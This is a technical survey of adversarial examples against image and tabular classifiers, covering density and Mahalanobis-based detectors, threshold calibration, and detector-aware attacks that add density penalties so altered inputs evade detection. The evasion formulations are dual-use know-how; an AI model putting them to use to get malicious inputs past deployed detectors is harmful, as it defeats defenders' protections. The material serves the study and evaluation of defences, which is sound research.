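# In-Distribution Adversarial Examples: Distance Penalties and Density-Based Detection

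## Adversarial examples, data density and detection

An adversarial example is a real input altered so that a classifier labels it wrongly while its true label stays the same. The usual illustrations are images. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) shows a photograph of a bagel beside an altered copy that looks the same to a human viewer, but that a neural network labels a piano. Logistic regression and tree-based models have the same weakness as deep networks, and the inputs can also be loan applications or PDF files.

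Nobody has found a general way to stop classifiers from making these errors, so some defenders try to detect the altered inputs instead. One family of detectors estimates how probable an input is among real data and rejects the improbable ones. Attackers have responded by penalizing improbable inputs in their search for errors. Below, $x$ is a clean sample (an unaltered input drawn from the data distribution), $y$ is its true label, and $\delta$ is the perturbation added to $x$ to produce the adversarial example $x' = x + \delta$.

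### How an attack works

Training adjusts a classifier's parameters $\theta$ to lower a loss $L$, a number that grows as the classifier gives less weight to the correct label. An attacker holds the parameters fixed and changes the input to push the loss up:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon .$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and the choice of norm determines how the size of a perturbation is measured. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single input value, the $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and the $L_0$ norm is the number of values changed. The budget is a proxy for the requirement that the true label stay the same, since a picture of a bagel still shows a bagel if every pixel changes only slightly.

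Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, solved this problem approximately in one step, with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

FGSM moves every input value by $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. It works because many small changes add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the output shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, so the effect grows with the number of inputs. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on pixels that run from 0 to 1, FGSM raised a simple classifier's error rate on handwritten digits to 99.9%.

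Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and corrects the result after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ returns the point to the nearest input within the budget. For the $L_\infty$ norm, this means clipping each value to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. (The method is called descent because it descends on the negative of the loss, which is the same as ascending on the loss.) FGSM is PGD with a single step and $\alpha = \varepsilon$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They took this as evidence that PGD is about the strongest attack that uses only gradients,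 and PGD has been a standard test ever since.

A second formulation replaces the fixed budget with a penalty on the size of the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, minimise $\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(x+\delta)$, where $\ell$ falls as the classifier comes to prefer the wrong label and the constant $c$ balances the two terms. An attacker can add any other quantity with a usable gradient to this objective, and attacks that stay close to the data distribution depend on this.

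### Small but improbable

Neither formulation refers to real data beyond the one sample it starts from, so a perturbation can be tiny by every norm and still produce a sample that hardly ever occurs. *Towards Generating Adversarial Examples on Mixed-type Data* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), which presents an attack on tables that combine numbers and categories, gives an example from a data set of loan applications. The applicant is 18 years old, and the attacker changes the entry for family status from "child" to "parent". This alters only one field, the smallest possible change under the $L_0$ norm. Neither value is unusual on its own, but 18-year-old parents are rare among the applicants, so a loan officer or a statistical test could pick out the record.

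Gradient attacks tend to end up in regions where real data are almost absent. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, point out that a classifier's output estimates how likely a label is given the input, not how likely the input itself is. Following its gradient can therefore lead away from real data. Training has barely constrained the classifier in these regions, so its output there can take nearly any value.

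### Two estimates of density

The density $p(x)$ of a distribution at a point $x$ is the probability that a sample falls in a small region around $x$, divided by the region's volume. A density-based detector estimates $p$ from clean samples and rejects an input when the estimate falls below a threshold $\tau$. Detectors usually use $\log p(x)$ because the densities of inputs with many features span enormous ranges.

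One way to estimate density is to count neighbours softly. The kernel density estimate places a bump on each of $n$ clean samples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and averages their heights at $x$:

$$\hat p(x) \;\propto\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x_i\|^2}{h^2}\right).$$

The bump in this formula is Gaussian, the usual choice, and its width $h$ is called the bandwidth. If $h$ is too small, the estimate is a row of separate spikes, and the detector rejects clean inputs that fall in the gaps between them. If $h$ is too large, the bumps merge and the estimate hardly distinguishes likely inputs from unlikely ones. More data allow a smaller bandwidth.

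Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, apply this estimate in feature space, using the activations of a neural network's last hidden layer instead of its raw inputs. They compare an input only with training samples of the class that the network predicts for it. Real images are supposed to lie near a data manifold, a low-dimensional surface inside the space of possible pixel settings. They use feature space because the deeper layers of a network tend to flatten that surface, which makes distance from it easier to measure.

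The other common estimate summarises the data by a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance is distance measured in units of that spread and those correlations. In its plain form it is

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)},$$

and in its squared form

$$D^2(x) = (x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

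With a single feature, $D$ is the number of standard deviations from the mean. Authors use the name "Mahalanobis distance" for both $D$ and $D^2$, so the value of a threshold depends on which one is meant. Attackers also use a version that replaces the mean with the clean sample. This version measures the perturbation $\delta$, and its square is $\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$.

This distance is large for the teenage parent because it accounts for the correlation between features. Suppose that age and number of children, each rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, have a correlation of 0.9. An applicant at $(-1.5, -1.5)$ is young with few children, and one at $(-1.5, +1.5)$ is young with many. Both lie 2.12 from the mean in Euclidean distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2.4 and 45 respectively, because number of children usually rises with age and the second applicant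 has many children despite being young.

For data that follow a Gaussian distribution, squared distance and density carry the same information. The density of a Gaussian with $k$ features is

$$p(x) = (2\pi)^{-k/2}\,(\det\Sigma)^{-1/2}\,\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12 (x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\right),$$

and taking logarithms gives

$$\log p(x) = \underbrace{-\tfrac{k}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac12\log\det\Sigma}_{\text{the same for every } x} \;-\; \tfrac12 D^2(x).$$

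The log-density is a constant minus half the squared distance, so rejecting low-density inputs is the same as rejecting distant ones. In the example, the squared distances are 2.4 and 45, so the density at the first applicant is about 1.8 billion times the density at the second. This equivalence holds only under the Gaussian assumption. If the data form two separate clusters, the mean lies in the empty space between them, and the Mahalanobis distance there is zero.

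Fitting one Gaussian per class eases that problem. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) does this in feature space. At each layer of the network, its detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance from the input's activations to every class mean, using one covariance matrix for all classes, and keeps the smallest distance. It then uses a weighted combination of the layers' scores to decide whether to flag the input. This detector has become a common baseline, and *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) states its underlying assumption that adversarial perturbations typically push samples away from the manifold of natural data.

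### Setting the threshold

The detector rejects samples whose density score falls below a threshold $\tau$, which determines the false positive rate, the share of clean samples wrongly rejected. Defenders usually choose $\tau$ without using adversarial examples. They score clean samples held out from fitting and set $\tau$ so that the tolerated share of those scores falls below it. Xu and colleagues reject samples that score below the 10th percentile of clean log-likelihoods, which gives a false positive rate of about 10%.

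If the features are Gaussian, the cut-off can be derived from theory. Rescaling them by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ gives $k$ independent standard normal variables, and $D^2$ is the sum of their squares. It therefore follows the chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom, which has mean $k$ and variance $2k$. With 16 features, the squared distance of clean data averages 16, with a standard deviation of about 5.7. According to Palomar College's *Critical Values for Chi-Square*, it exceeds 26.3 in 5% of cases and 32.0 in 1%. A detector that rejects inputs with $D^2 > 26.3$ thus has a false positive rate of 5%. The equivalent cut-off for the unsquared distance $D$ is $\sqrt{26.3} \approx 5.13$.

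In this example, adding one fixed perturbation $\delta$ to every clean sample raises the average squared distance from 16 to $16 + \delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. If the added term is 1 or 2, the altered inputs are hard to tell from clean ones by this test, but if it is 50, the detector catches nearly all of them. A detector with only an upper limit on distance also accepts inputs that are unusually close to the mean. The density is highest at the mean, where $D^2 = 0$, but clean samples with 16 features almost never come close to it.

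Comparing the plain distance with a chi-squared value meant for the squared distance miscalibrates the outlier threshold. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, correctly takes the square root of the chi-squared value before comparing it with the plain distance. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) defines an outlier as an input whose plain distance exceeds the chi-squared value itself. With 16 dimensions, which the paper uses for several data sets, that rule as written flags an input only if its squared distance exceeds 691. Clean Gaussian data would essentially never exceed that threshold, and an altered input could lie far outside the data and still count as in distribution.

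### What the attacker knows

How well a detector performs depends heavily on whether the attacker has taken it into account. A detector-unaware attack goes ahead without regard to any detector; PGD on the classifier alone is the standard case. A detector-aware attack, which many papers call adaptive, optimises against the classifier and a known detector together. In the simplest version the attacker subtracts a penalty from the objective:

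$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \lambda\, R(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon ,$$

where $R$ grows as the input becomes less probable. It can be a Mahalanobis distance or the negative of a log-density. The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the attack is held to the data distribution, and $\lambda = 0$ gives back the ordinary attack.

Detector-aware attackers differ in how much they know. An attacker with full knowledge has the trained classifier and the fitted detector, including their parameters. An attacker with limited knowledge knows what kind of system is in place but lacks the fitted version and its training data. Such an attacker usually collects other data from the same source, fits a substitute, and attacks it, relying on the resulting adversarial examples to work against the real system too. Biggio and colleagues describe this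 approach for an attacker who lacks the classifier, and Carlini and Wagner use it for one who has the classifier but not the detector. The second case is easy to misread in the literature because "white-box" commonly means full access to the classifier, without specifying whether the attacker knows about the detector. For example, *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a Mahalanobis detector for radiological images does well against typical white-box attacks, but still describes it as vulnerable to adaptive ones.

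*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports that a Mahalanobis detector, set to a 5% false positive rate on small colour photographs, caught 100% of the images from a detector-unaware attack. When the attacker added a very small penalty on Mahalanobis distance, the detector caught none, and the attack still met its own goal at least 99% of the time. A second detector, fitted to separate data the attacker had not used, did no better. These images carry much larger perturbations than ordinary adversarial examples, so the figures do not transfer directly to those. They do show that a detection rate against unaware attackers is not a measure of security.

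### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the classifier gets wrong, whether or not a detector flags them, so it can be badly misleading when a detector stands in front of the classifier. He, Stevens and colleagues ran PGD with the same settings on several tabular datasets. It fooled a small neural network 96.8% of the time on a dataset of phishing websites, but only 62.6% of the time on one of electricity prices. The outlier test flagged all the phishing inputs and none of the electricity inputs, so an attacker facing that test would have got no phishing inputs through but would have succeeded with 62.6% of the electricity inputs. The test's lenient cut-off makes the phishing result stronger, but may partly explain why the test flagged no electricity inputs.

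The quantity to report is therefore the undetected success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. It has to be counted input by input. He, Stevens and colleagues multiply the attack success rate by the share of inputs not flagged, which is correct only if attack success and detection are independent. Suppose an attack succeeds on half of its inputs and the detector flags half. The product is 25%, but the true rate is 0% if the flagged inputs are exactly the successful ones and 50% if they are exactly the failures. Xu and colleagues count individual inputs. Among samples that the classifier originally got right, they count an attack as successful only if the altered version is misclassified and not flagged.

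An undetected success rate means little without the detector's false positive rate, because a detector that rejects every input reduces the undetected success rate to zero. Carlini and Wagner found a milder case when they tested a different type of detector, a network trained to recognise adversarial photographs. To detect 70% of the adversarial images, it had to reject 40% of the clean ones as well.

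Feinman and colleagues based their detector on the view that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold because they would not arise naturally. They held that a density estimate can expose examples far from the training data of the predicted class, and they added a measure of the network's uncertainty to catch those very near that data. Carlini and Wagner argue that low density is a by-product of particular attacks, not an intrinsic property of adversarial examples, so an attacker who takes density into account can imitate real data and evade detection.

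## The case that density exposes adversarial examples

An attacker who alters a picture of a 3 has to leave it recognisable as a 3. If the alteration turns it into an 8, the true label changes too, and a classifier that labels it an 8 is correct. Feinman and colleagues base their case for detection on this constraint. They cite earlier work in which researchers changed what images showed by moving them carefully along the data manifold, and they infer that a perturbation which leaves the true label unchanged must push the image off the manifold. Each class occupies its own part of the manifold, so a 3 that a classifier mistakes for an 8 should lie outside both the region of real 3s and the region of real 8s.

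Feinman and colleagues assume this without proof. Some movements along the manifold, such as thickening the strokes of a 3, also preserve the label. But the assumption implies that an adversarial example should look unlike the real members of the class the network assigns to it, and anyone can test that.

### Density in the last hidden layer

The test estimates the kernel density at the input's position in feature space, using the training samples of the predicted class. If the network classifies an altered 3 as an 8, the score therefore depends on how far the image is from the training 8s in that space.

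Feinman and colleagues first tracked this score during an attack on a classifier of handwritten digits. They used the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes the same repeated gradient steps as PGD but starts from the clean image. As the attack proceeded, the density under the true class fell and the density under the wrong class rose. The two densities usually crossed near the step where the prediction changed.

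They used the network's uncertainty to detect examples that lie too close to the wrong class for density to expose. They ran the network 50 times on the same input, switching off a random set of units each time (dropout), and measured how much the predictions varied. A logistic regression then combined this uncertainty with the density score.

They tested on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and photographs of house numbers (SVHN). None of the attacks took the detector into account. Depending on the attack, between 90.5% and 98.5% of adversarial examples on MNIST had a lower density than the clean image they came from, and between 70.1% and 98.8% did on CIFAR-10. Similar shares had a lower density than copies of the clean image with random noise of the same size, so the drop was not a general effect of disturbing an image.

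A working detector has a harder task, because it receives the altered image without the original. Feinman and colleagues measured detection performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless input. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The harmless inputs included clean and noisy images.

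| AUC of density and uncertainty combined (%) | FGSM | BIM, stopped at the first error | BIM, continued | JSMA | Carlini–Wagner | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.6 | 97.2 | 82.1 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 92.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.2 | 81.1 | 95.4 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 85.5 |
| SVHN | 89.0 | 82.1 | 99.9 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 90.2 |

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes a few pixels at a time, picking those that most favour a chosen wrong label. This test used the version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that limits the number of changed pixels.

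These figures somewhat overstate how well density works alone, because they are for the combined detector, and its logistic regression was trained on examples of the same attacks. Pang, Du and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, later measured the density score alone, again using attacks that did not take the detector into account. On CIFAR-10 it reached an AUC of 99.7% against FGSM and 95.3% against the Carlini–Wagner attack. The AUC fell to 75.4% when the attack continued until the classifier was highly confident in the wrong label.

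Uncertainty was the less reliable of the two signals. When BIM continued well past the first error on CIFAR-10, density fell for 98.8% of the images, but uncertainty rose for only 4.0%. The attack had pushed the images so far into the wrong class that the network's predictions became steadier than on clean data. A detector trained to treat high uncertainty as a sign of attack will rank such images as unusually safe.

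### Distance to the nearest class

A year later, *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* replaced the kernel density with the squared Mahalanobis distance. The reason for expecting Gaussian features comes from the form of an ordinary classifier's last layer. Suppose that the activations $f$ for each class $c$ follow a Gaussian with its own mean $\mu_c$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ that all classes share, and let $\beta_c$ be the share of samples in class $c$. Up to a constant, the log-probability of class $c$ together with $f$ is then

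$$\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}f - \tfrac12\,\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log\beta_c - \tfrac12 f^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}f .$$

The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels when two classes are compared. The remaining terms form a linear function of $f$, which is what the final layer of a standard network computes. A network whose final layer classifies well might therefore have features that fit this Gaussian model. The shared linear form does not prove that they do, but assigning images to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the network's own output.

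At each layer, the detector averages the activations over image positions and finds the nearest class mean. It then shifts the input slightly to reduce the distance to that mean, and computes the layer's score from the new distance. The shift resembles FGSM but makes the input look more typical, and in the experiments it helped separate clean inputs from abnormal ones. A logistic regression then combines the layers' scores, using weights learned from labelled clean and adversarial inputs.

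The detector is therefore not a pure density test, because it needs adversarial examples to learn how to weight the layers. The experiments compared two ways of training it. In the first, the logistic regression trained on the same attack it was tested on. In the second, it trained only on FGSM and was tested on three stronger attacks, BIM, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool (which looks for the smallest step across the nearest decision boundary). All four attacks targeted only the classifier. The table gives the results for a residual network, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The rival detector combines kernel density with the classifier's confidence.

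| AUC on CIFAR-10 (%) | Trained on | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and confidence | the attack tested | 81.2 | 82.3 | 81.1 | 55.9 |
| Kernel density and confidence | FGSM only | 83.5 | 16.2 | 76.8 | 56.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | the attack tested | 99.9 | 99.6 | 91.6 | 95.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | FGSM only | 99.9 | 98.9 | 78.1 | 93.9 |

The 16.2% for kernel density and confidence against BIM is far worse than guessing. The detector usually ranked adversarial images as less likely to be adversarial than clean ones, probably because training on FGSM led it to treat low confidence as a sign of an attack, while BIM produces high confidence. The Mahalanobis detector had no such reversal. It was weakest against DeepFool, where its AUC after training on FGSM alone ranged from 72% to 93% across two networks and three data sets.

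The paper's introduction presents 95.8% as the share of Carlini–Wagner images caught at a 5% false positive rate, but the results table lists it as an AUC. An AUC averages over all thresholds, so a defender cannot use it to determine how many attacks get through at any particular threshold.

### Why the distance works

The detector's results are stronger than the Gaussian argument for it. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) point out that a network's last layer compares features by their direction, so the classes tend to spread outwards from the origin in different directions. One shared covariance cannot describe them all. Kamoi and Kobayashi instead attribute the detector's success to the directions along which clean data hardly vary.

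The squared distance splits into one term for each principal component, the uncorrelated directions along which the data spread:

$$D^2(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i},$$

where $y_i$ is the input's displacement from the mean along direction $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of clean data in that direction. Dividing by $\lambda_i$ magnifies small displacements wherever clean data are nearly constant. A displacement of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the squared distance along a direction with standard deviation 1, but it adds 100 along a direction with standard deviation 0.01.

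Kamoi and Kobayashi examined a residual network whose last layer had 512 features. A simple classifier using only the nine components with the largest variance labelled 94.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, the same as with all 512. With the other 503 it labelled 20.5% correctly, where guessing would give 10%. But those 503 components were better than the first nine at detecting unfamiliar images. They separated pictures of house numbers from the objects the network had learned with an AUC of 94.1%, compared with 88.1% for the first nine and 93.9% for the distance computed from all 512.

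The same pattern appeared in adversarial images, not only in foreign ones like the house numbers. FGSM images varied more than clean ones even along the directions that barely matter for classification. When Kamoi and Kobayashi dropped the first nine components and ignored the classes, detection of Carlini–Wagner images on CIFAR-10 fell only from 95.9% to 95.3%. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, the same simplification lowered detection of DeepFool images from 85.3% to 73.5%, so class information helps in some settings.

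This finding explains how density could expose adversarial examples. A gradient attack moves features in whatever direction changes the label, which also moves them along directions in which clean data barely vary. An attacker who is unaware of the detector has no reason to correct this extra movement. An attacker who is aware of it may be able to do so without undoing the attack, if those directions hardly affect the label. Later attackers did evade Mahalanobis detectors by penalising the distance.

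### Making evasion visible

Defenders of density-based detection can concede that evasion is possible but argue that it requires a perturbation too large for the attack to be useful. Carlini and Wagner evaded the kernel density detector by adding a density term to their attack's objective. Pang and colleagues accepted that result and kept the detector, but changed the classifier's training to confine clean samples to a region of feature space so thin that an attacker could enter it only with a large perturbation.

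Standard training rewards the network for giving the true class a high probability and ignores how it divides the remainder. Pang and colleagues wanted the remainder spread evenly over the wrong classes. With $L$ classes and $F(x)_j$ as the probability that the network assigns to class $j$, they minimise the reverse cross-entropy,

$$-\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{j\neq y}\log F(x)_j .$$

This trains the network to give the true class the lowest probability and all the other classes equal probabilities. Flipping the sign of the final layer's outputs after training gives the true class the highest probability and keeps the other classes equal.

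The geometry of feature space explains why this should hinder an attacker. Suppose clean samples lie on the set of points where one class leads and all the wrong classes tie, and a detector rejects anything off that set. The attacker then cannot take the shortest route to a particular wrong class, and must keep the wrong classes tied until the leading class drops to their level. At that point every class has probability $1/L$, or 10% with ten classes, so the attacker has moved the sample further and has almost no confidence in the wrong label. Pang and colleagues prove this for the ideal case. In practice, clean samples only cluster near the set, and kernel density is used in place of the ideal detector.

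The new loss barely changed accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a 32-layer network had an error rate of 7.02% with it and 7.13% without it. The loss usually improved the density detector's performance against attacks made without knowledge of the detector. The AUC rose from 75.4% to 91.8% for high-confidence Carlini–Wagner images, although it fell from 99.7% to 98.0% for FGSM.

In the more demanding test, the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier and the detector. This detector-aware attack penalises an image whenever its density falls below the median density of the training data. Pang and colleagues report the average distortion, measured as the root-mean-square change in pixel values on a 0 to 255 scale, and how many of the attack's images failed to reach the median density.

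| Data set | Training loss | Average distortion | Failed to reach median density |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | standard | 17.12 | 1% |
| MNIST | reverse | 31.59 | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 1.26 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | reverse | 3.89 | 12% |

Evading detection therefore required nearly twice the distortion on MNIST and three times as much on CIFAR-10. Pang and colleagues show examples with clearly visible noise and conclude that these images are not strictly adversarial, because a human could filter them out.

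The MNIST result is stronger than the CIFAR-10 result, where 88% of the attack's images still reached the median density of clean data. The CIFAR-10 distortion of 3.89 is also modest by current standards, since tests now commonly let an attacker change every pixel value by up to 8, which permits a root-mean-square change of 8. The median is a strict threshold, because a detector that used it would reject half of all clean images. At a usable threshold, some of the images that fell short would pass, and the attacker could use less noise. Finally, a picture of a cat still shows a cat after visible noise is added, and the noise exposes the attack only if a person looks at the image.

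Pang and colleagues also tested attackers with limited knowledge, who had to craft their images on a substitute network. Fewer than half of those images fooled the target classifier on MNIST, and fewer than 15% did on CIFAR-10. These attacks were weak because they transferred poorly from one network to another, and density had little to do with that.

### A guarantee from two geometries

By 2026, defenders had moved from measuring detection to trying to prove it. *Provable Adversarial Detection* presents a detector that compares an input's neighbours in two spaces and looks for a mismatch. It does not estimate density, but it keeps the idea that an attack disturbs an input's relation to real data.

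One space is the network's feature space, where clean images of a class cluster together. The other contains the images after prime quantisation. The defender scales each pixel value to an integer, then rounds it up or down to a neighbouring prime according to a secret bit for that pixel. For example, a pixel of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so its new value is 0.37 or 0.41. A small perturbation can move an image into the wrong cluster in feature space while barely changing its position among the rounded images.

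The Gromov–Wasserstein distance measures the mismatch. It compares two sets of points that live in different spaces by looking only at the distances within each set:

$$\mathrm{GW}^2(\mu,\nu) = \inf_{\gamma}\int \big|\,d_X(x,x') - d_Y(y,y')\,\big|^2 \, d\gamma(x,y)\, d\gamma(x',y').$$

$\mu$ and $\nu$ describe the two sets, and $\gamma$ ranges over all ways of matching the points of one to the points of the other. The result is small if some matching makes the two patterns of distances agree. The detector computes this quantity for the positions of an input's neighbours and for their class labels, and also compares the labels directly. It does this for the nearest neighbours and for a few cluster centres that represent the data as a whole. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, then uses the resulting six numbers to decide whether the input is adversarial.

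The central theorem bounds the mismatch from above for clean inputs and from below for adversarial ones. If the lower bound exceeds the upper one by a margin $\tau$, and the computed distance is accurate to within $\tau/3$, a threshold between them makes no errors. Both bounds hold with high probability, on several assumptions:

- Distances between clean images concentrate around a typical value.
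- The average squared movement of the features under a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ is at most $d\sigma^2\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the dimension and $\sigma^2$ a constant.
- The gaps between neighbouring primes stay below a known limit.
- In feature space, the perturbation does not change which images are the nearest neighbours.

The guarantee is weaker than "provable" suggests, because the theorem allows $\tau$ to be zero, in which case it guarantees nothing. The paper estimates that the margin grows in proportion to $d\sigma^2\varepsilon^2$, minus a term for the squared radius of clean neighbourhoods among the rounded images. But its bound on that radius grows with $\sqrt d$, so the subtracted term can grow as fast as the first, and higher resolution alone does not guarantee a positive margin. The theorems also cover only the nearest neighbours. In experiments, the detector was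 roughly 65% to 83% accurate with features from either scale alone, and needed both to reach 97% or more.

The detector performed well in tests against attacks that were not designed to evade it. On CIFAR-10, it classified inputs as clean or adversarial with 97.8% accuracy under PGD and 97.0% under Carlini–Wagner, and it exceeded 95% on 12 of 13 attacks. Accuracy was 85.7% on the remaining attack, Gaussian blur, which distorts both spaces in similar ways. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, accuracy ranged from 95.6% to 97.8% over six attacks.

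The same comparison suggests that the 2018 figures are out of date. The Mahalanobis detector still reached 91.3% against PGD on CIFAR-10, but only 73.6% against Carlini–Wagner. On ImageNet it scored 50.0% on all six attacks, no better than guessing, with AUCs between 49% and 55%. The early success on small images clearly did not carry over to ImageNet in this comparison, though a rival's implementation of a baseline can understate its performance.

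A further test used attackers who knew the network and the detector's whole design except the secret bits. They maximised the classifier's loss while keeping the altered image's features close to those of the clean image in both spaces, averaging over guesses at the bits. The detector's accuracy fell to between 84% and 90% on three data sets. The detector still hindered these attackers, but the test was limited because the attack penalised movement away from the clean image, which is only a stand-in for the six numbers that the detector computes. The secret bits may also protect less than they seem to. With pixel values scaled to four digits, neighbouring primes are at most 36 apart, so the rounding shifts a pixel by less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image. An attacker without the secret bits can therefore predict the rounded image almost exactly.

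### Diffusion models and batches of queries

Modern image generators offer a more direct way to estimate density. By learning to remove noise from images, a diffusion model learns the gradient of the log-density, known as the score, which points towards more probable images. According to the survey *Anomaly Detection and Generation with Diffusion Models* (2025), recovering the density itself from the score takes a lot of computation and is prone to error for high-dimensional data. Many of these models also work in a transformed space, where the density may not match that of the original data. The survey covers anomalies in general, but the same difficulties apply to a detector of adversarial images.

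A detector can avoid the problem by using the score directly. Zhang and colleagues (2023) add various amounts of noise to an input and average the score that a diffusion model gives for the noisy copies. In the tests in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, their detector was usually the closest competitor, with an accuracy of 90% to 98% on CIFAR-10 and 88% to 95% on ImageNet against attackers who were unaware of it. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that a diffusion-based detector has since proved vulnerable to adaptive attacks that use diffusion models.

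Zhou and colleagues hold that attacks push inputs off the manifold, but they test many inputs at once. The defender keeps a reference set of clean samples, collects a window of incoming queries and tests whether the two could come from the same distribution. To set the threshold, the defender pools the two sets, reshuffles them repeatedly and records how large a difference arises by chance. This fixes the false alarm rate in advance, per window rather than per input.

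Earlier tests of this kind mainly compared the average position of the two sets in a feature space and needed many queries. One detected 91% of adversarial batches of 100 queries but only 59% of batches of 20. USAD instead compares how widely the features spread and how they respond to added random noise. With batches of ten, it detected nearly every attack that changed pixel values by at most 4 out of 255. Zhou and colleagues report that it also withstood an attack designed against it.

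Testing the spread of a batch also catches inputs that sit unusually close to the mean. An upper limit on Mahalanobis distance accepts these inputs, but a batch of them is more tightly packed than real data. The test can miss a single adversarial input hidden among many clean ones, which is enough for an attacker who needs only one success. In the experiments, at least a fifth of each batch was adversarial. Harmless changes in the incoming data can also trigger the test, because it detects a change of distribution whatever the cause.

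## Attacks that imitate legitimate data through a kernel density term

Security researchers studied attacks that imitate normal data long before anyone measured the density of adversarial images. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, padded an attack's system calls (its requests to the operating system) with harmless ones until the sequence matched what an intrusion detector had recorded as normal. Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, made the byte frequencies of attack traffic match those of normal network traffic.

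In 2013, Biggio and colleagues expressed mimicry of legitimate data as a term that gradient descent can optimize. Feinman and colleagues proposed their density-based detector four years later, so the term originally had a purpose other than evading such a detector.

### A density term in the objective

The attack targets a classifier with two classes, legitimate and malicious. The classifier's score $g$ is positive for inputs that it labels malicious and negative for the rest. The attacker starts from a malicious input $x$ and searches for an altered version $x'$ with the lowest possible score. A score just below zero would not be safe, because the defender could catch borderline inputs by shifting the threshold slightly. The objective is

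$$\min_{x'}\; g(x') - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(-\frac{d(x',x_i)}{h}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x',x)\le d_{\max},$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are samples that the classifier labels legitimate. The sum divided by $n$ is a kernel density estimate, up to a constant, over the legitimate samples alone. The distance $d$ depends on the application, and $d_{\max}$ is the perturbation budget. An attacker who lacks the trained classifier replaces $g$ with the score of a substitute fitted to other data.

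At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of the objective, rescales it to unit length and moves the input a fixed distance against it. If this takes the input further than $d_{\max}$ from the original, the attacker projects it back. The search stops when a step no longer improves the objective noticeably. The experiments used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute changes to all features. With that distance, the gradient of the objective is

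$$\nabla g(x') + \frac{\lambda}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x'-x_i\|_1}{h}\right)\operatorname{sign}(x'-x_i).$$

(The published formula has $x'-x_i$ where it should have $\operatorname{sign}(x'-x_i)$.) A step against the first part of the gradient lowers the classifier's score, and a step against the second moves the input towards the legitimate samples, the nearest of which have the most weight. With a bandwidth of 10, a legitimate sample at distance 10 has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 50 has 0.007.

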